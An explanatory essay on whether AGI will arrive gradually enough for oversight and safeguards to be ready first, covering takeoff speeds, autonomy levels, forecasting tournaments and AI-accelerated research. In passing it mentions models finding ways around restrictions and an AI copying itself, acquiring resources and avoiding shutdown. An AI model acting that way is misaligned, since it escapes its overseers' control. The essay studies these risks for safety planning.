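# Whether artificial general intelligence will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to come first

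## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for building AGI without severe harm, and describes it as plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. If AI does become able to do most human work over some number of years, will the means of overseeing it be ready before people trust it to act alone?

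Some forecasters and developers are hopeful because they expect the abilities to arrive in stages, and at each stage people could stop a new model from acting on its own until they had learned to supervise it. Others reply that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which may shorten the stages, and that a company whose rivals let their models act freely will find it hard not to do the same. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because "gradual" has at least three meanings in the debate, and a forecast can be right in one sense and wrong in another.

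### The terms

Writers define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, collects the definitions in use. OpenAI's founding charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work". Some forecasters require a system that matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Shah and colleagues plan for one that equals the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Under the definition used here, a small firm with AGI could give one system both its bookkeeping and its contracts and get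 work at least as good as its present staff's.

Autonomy is how far an AI system may act, and for how long, without a person approving what it does. A household thermostat is not intelligent, but it has a lot of autonomy because it runs all winter with nobody watching.

Safeguards are the technical, organisational and legal measures that keep a system's behaviour within acceptable bounds. For example, a bank may require two signatures on a large transfer, which protects against both careless and dishonest clerks. Shah and colleagues want something similar for AI. They would train a model to behave well but also treat it as an untrusted insider in case the training failed, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

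Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. A driving instructor with dual controls has oversight of a learner, but the extra brake would not help much if the instructor could not tell a safe overtaking manoeuvre from a reckless one. Overseeing very capable AI poses roughly the same difficulty. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the system's ability pulls further ahead of the supervisor's, especially at machine speed and scale, so their plan relies on AI to help supervise.

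Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes his scheme alongside others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers to measure takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) observed that a longer takeoff may give people the chance to intervene if an early system turns out to have a design flaw. Sarma also cautioned that in the popular picture of an "intelligence explosion", speed refers to how fast the systems themselves improve, which is different from how much change people notice around them.

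### One model, two amounts of autonomy

An office worker asks an AI model to answer a client who wants to move a delivery date. The model reads the earlier messages, checks the calendar and saves a good reply as a draft, which the worker reads and sends. The following week, someone changes a setting to let the same model send messages itself. When the client writes again, the model replies before the worker is awake.

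The model writes no better in the second week than in the first, but it now sends messages without asking. In the first week, the worker had a chance to notice a wrong date in the draft. In the second, the client is the first person to see it, and may have booked a lorry before anyone notices the mistake.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) base their account in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* on this difference. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the system's capability, and point out that a highly capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare agents to employees, who are often able to do a task but must still ask first. The authors work at ExxonMobil and use the example of a data engineering agent deployed there. The company rated the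 agent's capability as high but deliberately gave it less freedom than that rating would have allowed, based on the risk, how easily people could undo its actions, and how ready the organisation was.

AI could therefore be very capable while doing little on its own authority, as the hopeful argument requires. But published test scores are a poor guide to autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers use these terms, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability. Capability also tempts people to grant more autonomy. After a model has written ninety-nine good emails, the worker starts to feel that approving the hundredth is a waste of time, and the case for removing the approval step gets stronger even though no one has improved the safeguards.

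How much oversight a system needs also depends on the setting. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps may need very little, while one that acts independently may need strict checks and continuous monitoring. The tools a system can use matter too. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that runs unattended in the background all day but has access only to a calculator. It has high autonomy but gives little cause for concern.

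### Three meanings of "gradual"

When AI developers call progress gradual or continuous, they often mean that ability makes no large jumps relative to the computing power and research put in. Shah and colleagues base their plan on such an assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They allow for some surprises, provided these are small, rare and confined to narrow skills. The assumption is attractive because engineers could test their safeguards on each model and strengthen them for the next, which would be somewhat better by an amount they could extrapolate from those inputs.

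Gradual can also mean slow in calendar time, which the first meaning does not imply. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difference with Mount Everest. The mountain's face is continuous, in that any point on it is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down it would still be a bad idea.

The two meanings diverge when AI does AI research. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and every 1,000 researcher-years of work raise its models' ability by one step. The models improve by one step a year, so the safety team has a year to study each new one. Then the models become good enough to do the work of 9,000 more researchers. The company now does 10,000 researcher-years of work each year, so its models improve by ten steps a year and the safety team has only about five weeks to study each one. A graph of ability against research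 effort is still a straight line, because each step takes the same amount of research, but a graph of ability against the date turns sharply upward.

A real company would not follow this arithmetic exactly. Experiments need computing power as well as researchers, and the supply of computing power would not suddenly grow tenfold. On the other hand, each step would make the automated researchers better at their work. Shah and colleagues accept the basic point. If AI reaches expert level at this kind of research, they see a significant chance of a large jump relative to calendar time. They say their continuity assumption would still hold, because the amount of research going in would have jumped too. They make no assumption about speed in calendar time.

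Many readers have missed the difference between smooth and slow progress because people have used the label "slow takeoff" for progress that is merely smooth. The essay *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that smooth progress may well be faster than abrupt progress, because existing AI helps to produce more AI at every point.

The remaining meaning of "gradual" is slow to spread through the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when an ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is part of widely used products; and when it begins to show in productivity or employment. The gaps between them can be long. After American factories first adopted electricity, the gains took two to four decades to show across whole sectors. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on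 jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. But Sarma and colleagues doubt that the gaps will be as long for AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption.

Slow adoption of AI is reassuring for people planning for the labour market, but much less so for people worried about safety, because a dangerous ability can do damage before most businesses have heard of it. The company that built the model is also best placed to use it immediately to build the next one.

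### Time available and time needed

With the meanings apart, the question becomes a comparison of two lengths of time. The time available is the warning period, which runs from the first clear signs of a dangerous ability to the arrival of systems that could do severe harm with it. The time needed is however long it takes to develop safeguards, test them and put them into use. Deliberate restraint can add to the time available. Write W for the warning period, R for what restraint adds, and N for the time that safeguards still need when the first signs appear. Safeguards come first if

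W + R ≥ N.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the warning period is 18 months and safeguards need 30. Restraint then has to add 12 months. If automated research cuts the warning period to nine months and nothing else changes, restraint has to add 21. Each month of lost warning requires another month of restraint, unless the safeguards can be ready sooner.

Safeguards can be made ready sooner, to some extent. Shah and colleagues argue for preparing before there is clear evidence of the ability in question. They favour measures that developers can add quickly to the models they already train, partly because it is unclear whether approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. AI can also do some of the safety research. This strengthens an old objection to Bostrom's scheme, that the work required to make a system safe is a better measure than elapsed time. If AI multiplies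 the work that a safety team can do in a month, a short takeoff allows more preparation than its length suggests. But some of what safeguards need can't be sped up this way, such as legislation, which depends on the legislature's calendar, and trial periods, which are valuable partly because they are long.

The warning period also differs by ability. Sarma and colleagues note that AI may pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion before it counts as general by any definition, and the signs of these abilities will appear at different times. A warning period counted only from the arrival of AGI would start late for some of them.

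A company can exercise restraint by withholding autonomy from a model it already has, so that a person must approve any action that could do serious harm. It can also take longer to build the next model, which people in the field call pacing. Withholding autonomy makes the model somewhat less convenient for the company and lets research continue, but it does nothing about a stolen copy, since the thief decides what that copy may do. Pacing delays new abilities, but a company that does it alone gives up more than it would by withholding autonomy.

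### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI-driven research is already happening. Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic from the inside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and the team tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it.

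The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble messier work. Outsiders also cannot check much of it. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Still, even a doubling halves the calendar time between one level of ability and the next, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year.

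Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when overall progress runs, or the company expects it to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a stock-market filing in early November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

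Ordinary businesses seem to be moving more cautiously. Zheng and colleagues expect most uses of AI agents to stay at levels where people either do the work with AI's help or supervise the AI, and they would want much stronger justification for going further.

Forecasts have moved sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates to mean that the use of AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now think AI systems will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather keep them than the world's best human team working without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. The 2027 forecast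 assumes no deliberate, substantial slowdown. Lifland and colleagues hope that assumption proves false, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

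## The argument that safeguards can come first

People who expect safeguards to be ready in time usually believe that people will have everything in order before they let AI act alone. This argument, which could be called "ducks in a row," has four separate premises.

1. AGI will arrive in stages that people can see.
2. Developers decide how much autonomy the AI at each stage gets.
3. Developers will withhold autonomy until oversight is ready.
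4. People can get oversight ready in the time this gives them.

If all four hold, no AI system gets dangerous autonomy before people are able to supervise it.

### Why it needs all four

Suppose a company trains a model that can run a chemical plant better than the engineers can. The company learns this from tests before connecting the model to any valves. For the first year, the model recommends settings, and an engineer checks them and enters them by hand. During that year the company records the model's mistakes, adds alarms for the serious ones and trains a second system to check the first, and then it lets the model control the valves.

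If the tests miss the ability, the company won't know to withhold it. The company might already have put the model in charge of some minor system, believing the model could do little else.

Even when the tests work, the company's caution has no effect on what the model does once someone steals a copy, a customer switches off the approval step, or the model finds a way around its restrictions.

A company that has control may also decline to use it, for instance because a rival plant has stopped paying engineers to work nights. A company that does wait may find that its oversight isn't improving. Under this argument, developers would hold back "until" oversight is ready, which could take a very long time. If the engineer still can't tell good settings from bad ones after five years, the company must either leave a useful model idle or trust it blindly.

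In the inequality W + R ≥ N, the warning period W comes from AI developing in visible stages. The delay R from restraint requires developers who are both able and willing to hold back. The claim that oversight can be ready in time sets an upper limit on N, the time needed to prepare safeguards.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the premises aren't really independent. A slow and visible approach to AGI would give safety researchers more time and also reduce the disadvantages of waiting. But the figure can't be higher than the chance of the least likely premise. Someone who sees an even chance that developers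 will hold back can't give the whole argument more than 50 per cent, however sure they are of the other premises.

The argument could fail without leading to catastrophe. An AI system with too much autonomy might still behave well, or do harm that people can repair. A low estimate of AI risk is therefore poor evidence that the person giving it expects safeguards to come first.

People who are worried also argue from chains of premises. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, summarises one from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that AI systems able to plan and to understand their own situation would become feasible by 2070, and an 80 per cent chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave a 40 per cent chance that systems that never seek power in unintended ways would be much harder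 to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. He also gave a 65 per cent chance that some deployed systems would seek power with very damaging results, such as a trillion dollars of harm. The product of these probabilities is about 14 per cent.

So each side can object that the other's prediction requires too many things to happen. One participant in a later study, described below, made both objections, writing that extinction "looks conjunctive" in a summary of the sceptics' view and that non-extinction "looks conjunctive" in an argument for the worried side. Which outcome seems to require more depends a good deal on what you expect to happen if nobody does anything special.

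### Who has made the argument

In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed several researchers who were fairly optimistic about AI safety. A common reason for their optimism was that they expected AGI to develop gradually, with people fixing problems as they found them. Rohin Shah, one of those interviewed and now the first-named author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, expected researchers who found a broken system to stop and correct it rather than patch over the fault. This is less reassuring about faults that nobody notices.

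OpenAI took a related position in its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The company preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to adapt and governments would have time to make rules. It didn't promise that the transition would be gradual, and a company that sincerely wants a slow transition can still contribute to a fast one.

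Some of the clearest statements of the argument come from people who don't believe it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked people who were worried about AI to summarise the sceptics' best points. One participant, under the alias Ume, wrote that "dangers will be apparent before they reach critical levels and can be addressed then". Another, Teshi, said that sceptics expect there to be time to learn by trial and error before anyone builds an AI that could defeat all of humanity. Teshi personally thought the leading companies were reckless and were skipping straightforward safety measures.

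A sceptic with the alias James thought AI experts undervalued "very good but not perfect guardrails", and compared humanity to an immune system. On this view, people will respond when an AI does something bad, so one bad incident isn't enough to make a much worse one likely.

By September 2026 at least one developer had stopped relying on the last premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he could do some of the slowing himself. He still wants safeguards to come first, but he doubts that they will at the current speed.

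### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the best record of how careful forecasters argued about these premises. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people who had made accurate predictions in the past, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

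They worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers used what they call reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Each person also predicted the other forecasters' answers, and scored well if those predictions were accurate.

Hadshar gives the median answers on AI. (The number of superforecasters in these results is 88 rather than 80.)

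| Outcome caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. But both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the major risks to humanity.

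There are reasons to be careful with either column. A reader commenting on Hadshar's summary points out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a leading concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. In the same comments, some participants complained about the quality of their colleagues' work, and one remembered a forecaster who estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought the participants had spread their discussion too thinly over 59 questions and should have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability.

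Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers, as measured by reciprocal scores, tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. The five AI experts with the best scores gave a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole. But five is a tiny group, and the superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another, which may mean only that they knew one another's opinions.

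The teams' written reasons are more useful than the percentages because they cover every part of the argument. Some forecasters expected danger to be visible and "regulation and control" to develop if and when AI became a risk. On autonomy, one wrote, "I just don't see AI being given enough control over anything dangerous enough". Another team recorded the view that "a human will always be kept in the loop". Others pointed to the growth of AI safety research or expected AI systems to act as checks on one another.

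Their opponents had a reply on each point. One team worried that someone might get AGI unexpectedly by making a model four times as large, and that neither companies nor society would be prepared. Another expected people to hand over responsibility for efficiency and convenience. A third argued that safety research was falling behind. It cited what it admitted was a single data point, an earlier forecasting contest in which people had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

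The sharpest disagreement was over nuclear weapons. A forecaster on one team saw no reason to give AI any control over them, because nuclear warfare has built-in delays and faster decisions would add risk without benefit. A different team noted that armed forces were already looking for ways to decide faster when they suspect a nuclear attack, which might lead them to use AI. Both sides agreed that handing over control would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether people would do it anyway. The foolishness of doing so is a weaker reason than it seems for confidence that they won't.

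Many of the low estimates had little to do with safeguards. A common argument was that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. That may well be right, but it is no reason to think oversight will be ready first.

### Two months of arguing about it

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and much more discussion. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. They asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which they defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

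The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20. Even some of that small convergence was a response to the news. GPT-4 had just appeared, and three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. One of them went from 60 per cent to 30. These participants had previously doubted that society would restrain AI.

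Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments fairly well. However, when the sceptics described the worried position, they left out the first claim on the worried group's own list, that humanity's survival needs many things to go right.

Both groups also thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

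The sceptics and the worried group disagree widely about how long the warning period will be. Someone who expects centuries to pass between AI that can do most work and AI that runs the world will naturally expect people to sort out oversight in that time, while someone who expects all of it within about twenty years will not. The Forecasting Research Institute says more research is needed on why the sceptics expect such a long interval. The sceptics also tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

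The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected companies to test critical systems heavily and governments to be cautious. James added that people tend to do more to prevent a danger the more they worry about it. The worried group answered that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems. A participant called Vincent expected incentives to push developers towards systems that act with less human supervision, contrary to the claim that developers will withhold autonomy.

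Someone can think the risk is low without having much faith in safeguards. In a recorded call with Wesley, who was from the worried group, the sceptic Blake forecast a risk of about one in a thousand. When Wesley asked about current safeguards, Blake said they didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Blake guessed that safeguards would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley couldn't see how this fitted with one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for possibilities nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should turn out well.

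The "ducks in a row" argument at least describes how people would make things turn out well. Blake was similarly optimistic without believing the argument's last premise. Anyone who cites superforecasters' low numbers to support the claim that safeguards will come first should check whether the forecasters believed that claim.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events that might settle the matter by 2030. One of the best was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Nine of the 11 sceptics said such a finding would make them more worried. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected that learning whether it had happened would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by only about 1.2 points.

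### How the forecasts have fared

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and events have since moved faster than some of its forecasts predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

AI progressed faster than either group expected. On three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, the AI experts had estimated a 21 to 44 per cent chance of results as good as those that occurred, and the superforecasters a 7 to 20 per cent chance. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had estimated an 8.6 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The average estimate across the four results was about 25 per cent for the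 experts and about 10 per cent for the superforecasters.

Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither group beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

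The people who did well on these questions disagreed about the long-term danger, so everyone else can't simply follow them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. As a group, the most accurate forecasters were neither especially worried nor especially calm.

So the record weakens one of the reasons for the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, but it doesn't refute the estimates. Some forecasters thought dangerous AI would take more than a century to arrive. Others thought that people would keep control of it, or that humanity is hard to kill. A mathematics medal has little bearing on either of those last two reasons.

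A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much the forecasts depended on when AGI arrives. The superforecasters who replied had put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, and raised it to 1 per cent when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The AI experts went from 2 per cent to 6. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, then, faster progress should raise their estimates several times over but still leave them low. However, "by 2070" allowed for more than four decades of preparation. The survey had no question about AGI arriving within five or ten years, which would have been a much harder test of the idea that people will have time to prepare.

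More of the forecasting questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and experts put it at 9 per cent. Both figures look low compared with current forecasts such as those of Lifland and colleagues, though those forecasts use a different definition.

Forecasters' errors about the speed of AI progress matter more to the argument about safeguards than the estimates of extinction risk. The forecasters underestimated progress even though they were trying hard and were rewarded for accuracy. If AI companies and governments plan their safeguards around similar expectations, they will start late.

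### What each side disputes

People who argue publicly about AI risk disagree on much the same points. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers. They collected 1,943 conclusions and sorted the premises behind them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

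Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk. The models compared optimistic ones with pessimistic ones and classified 82 per cent of the pairs as incompatible. The figure for jobs was 37 per cent, because an optimistic and a pessimistic opinion about employment can often both be right. On existential risk, the two sides differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Neither side wanted extinction, and they rarely disagreed about the present state of the technology.

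The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks gradual, iterative development and countermeasures will keep the risks manageable. For example, he expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, people would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a disaster. Koçak and colleagues trace the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy to questions such as how fast AI's abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

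LeCun is therefore arguing that AGI will arrive in visible stages and that people can prepare at each one. Yampolskiy denies that they can ever prepare well enough. If he is right, no amount of waiting helps, because N has no upper limit. LeCun is also reassured by how quickly breakthroughs spread through the industry, since no single company would gain a lasting advantage. But this spread also complicates the argument that safeguards can come first, because many companies would soon have the same ability and all of them would have to hold it back.

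The two men also set different standards. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee of permanent safety, which no engineer can give for a bridge or an aircraft either. The "ducks in a row" argument requires less, provided that mistakes remain small enough to correct. James, the sceptic who liked imperfect guardrails, would call oversight ready when it catches nearly all serious failures and people can repair the rest, but Yampolskiy would say that a single failure of the wrong kind could be catastrophic.

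## Estimating how much warning there will be

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree partly about how fast AI's abilities will arrive. Forecasters have several ways of measuring that speed, and some would give much earlier warning than others. A measure based on the world economy would show a takeoff only after AI had spread through many businesses. A measure based on activity inside AI companies would show it sooner, but mainly to the people who work there.

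### Measures of takeoff

The best-known test comes from Paul Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), which calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so it takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be obvious. In a slow takeoff, people would see at least four years of such growth before the economy doubled in a single year, and they could do a lot to prepare in that time. Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely but still puts the chance of a fast one at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

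Economic output is a late sign of a takeoff, because AI can double it only after farms, hospitals and shipping firms have adopted AI. A company might go from AI that helps with research to AI that outperforms every expert before most of these organizations have done so. The economy would then look almost normal until shortly before its growth became explosive. Christiano's definition would correctly label that a fast takeoff, but nobody could have used it to predict the takeoff.

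Tom Davidson's model measures takeoff by AI's abilities, from AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. Slow adoption wouldn't hide a takeoff on this measure, because it counts jobs that AI could do even if nobody uses it for them. But it requires estimating how well AI would do jobs it has never done.

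The AI Futures Project, the group behind the November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, bases its predictions on milestones inside AI companies. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The Superhuman AI Researcher, which the group now expects in 2027, passes a similar test, with researchers in place of engineers. To get from the first to the second, AI needs "research taste", the group's term for judgement about which experiments are worth running. The last milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The first two milestones depend on what a company would prefer, so a company can reach them without firing anybody and without outsiders knowing.

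The group first forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive from METR's time horizons, which measure how long a coding task AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes serious weaknesses in that method. Nobody knows what length of task would show that a company can do without its engineers, or whether any length would, and people extend the same trend in very different ways. The forecasters now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. The gain doubles from 0.5 to 1 when engineers go from working 1.5 times as fast with AI to working twice as fast. The forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double and extend the trend to the level of an Automated Coder.

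These forecasts change a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months of new evidence.

### How often technologies jump

The warning period would be very short if one new model were far more capable than the last. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* looks at how often other technologies have made jumps like that. It measures a jump by extending the past trend and calculating how many years of progress at the old rate the jump equals. Computer chess made a jump of a little over five years in 2007.

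Jumps of more than about ten years' progress seem to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five, knew of several other likely cases and had not finished looking, so its count gives only a rough base rate. The count also leaves out the first appearance of anything new. For example, the first scooter of a given brand was an infinite jump in the number of such scooters, but a small change in how people got around.

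AI Impacts finds the arguments that AGI will be an exception unconvincing, though it considers the question open. One argument is that humans became far more successful than other apes in a short stretch of evolutionary time, so ability may leap forward near the human level. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things humans are unusually good at, such as developing theories of physics. If it had been, it might well have produced mediocre physicists first. AI companies do aim directly at the abilities they want, which makes a series of mediocre versions more likely.

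Another argument is that skills develop unevenly. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to drive everywhere, it may be much better than any person at noticing bicycles. Likewise, the first AI that can replace a researcher completely may be superhuman at most of the job. AI Impacts answers that the same unevenness should appear whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. Employers also seldom have to replace a person all at once, since the new technology can start by helping that person.

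The feedback loop from AI research is different because it doesn't require a jump. Each step could be only slightly quicker than the last, and the result might still feel like a jump to anyone watching. AI Impacts was sceptical of this too, because feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate everything else. It would change its mind given strong reasons to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or numerical models that pointed to very fast growth. The evidence from 2026 at least begins to provide both.

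An acceleration would barely register on AI Impacts' scale. If a company makes two years of ordinary progress in one year, spread over several models, it is only one year ahead of the old trend, far short of a ten-year jump. The low base rate of such jumps is therefore a good reason to doubt that the next model will be far better than the present one, but it doesn't show how many new models will arrive next year.

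### Small steps in less and less time

Google DeepMind's continuity assumption is also about the size of jumps, but relative to the computing power and research used to produce them. Researchers often measure such progress in effective compute, which *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines by how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. If the newer model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

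Shah and colleagues rely on continuity because they don't expect to foresee every problem. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed something major. Smaller steps let them plan for the abilities that might emerge over the next few increases in scale and postpone planning for the most powerful systems.

However, they acknowledge that smooth progress could still be fast. They find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway loop, which would leave people "very little calendar time in which to notice and react". They respond that AI may have to take on more of the safety work, but this requires people to trust AI with that work when they have little chance to check it.

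An invented example shows how much time this could cost. Suppose that ten equal steps separate today's AI from AI that could do severe harm, and that each step takes six months. The ten steps take 60 months. Now suppose that each model helps to build the next, so that every step takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. The total is

6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 27 months.

The last step takes 6 × 0.8⁹ months, or about three and a half weeks. Progress is continuous in both cases because every step is the same size.

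Most of the lost time comes from the last steps, when people need it most. The table assumes that the first clear sign of danger appears after step five. Its last row adds a bottleneck that makes every step take at least three months, perhaps because a company needs that long to train and test a model.

| Pace | All ten steps | Warning (last five steps) | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months per step | 60 months | 30 months | 6 months |
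| Each step takes 80% as long as the last | 26.8 months | 6.6 months | 0.8 months |
| The same, but never under three months | 35.7 months | 15 months | 3 months |

Acceleration cuts the total time by 55 per cent but the warning period by 78 per cent. The bottleneck restores much of the warning period but changes nothing during the first four steps. People who disagree about whether there is a bottleneck could therefore each find the same early data consistent with their view.

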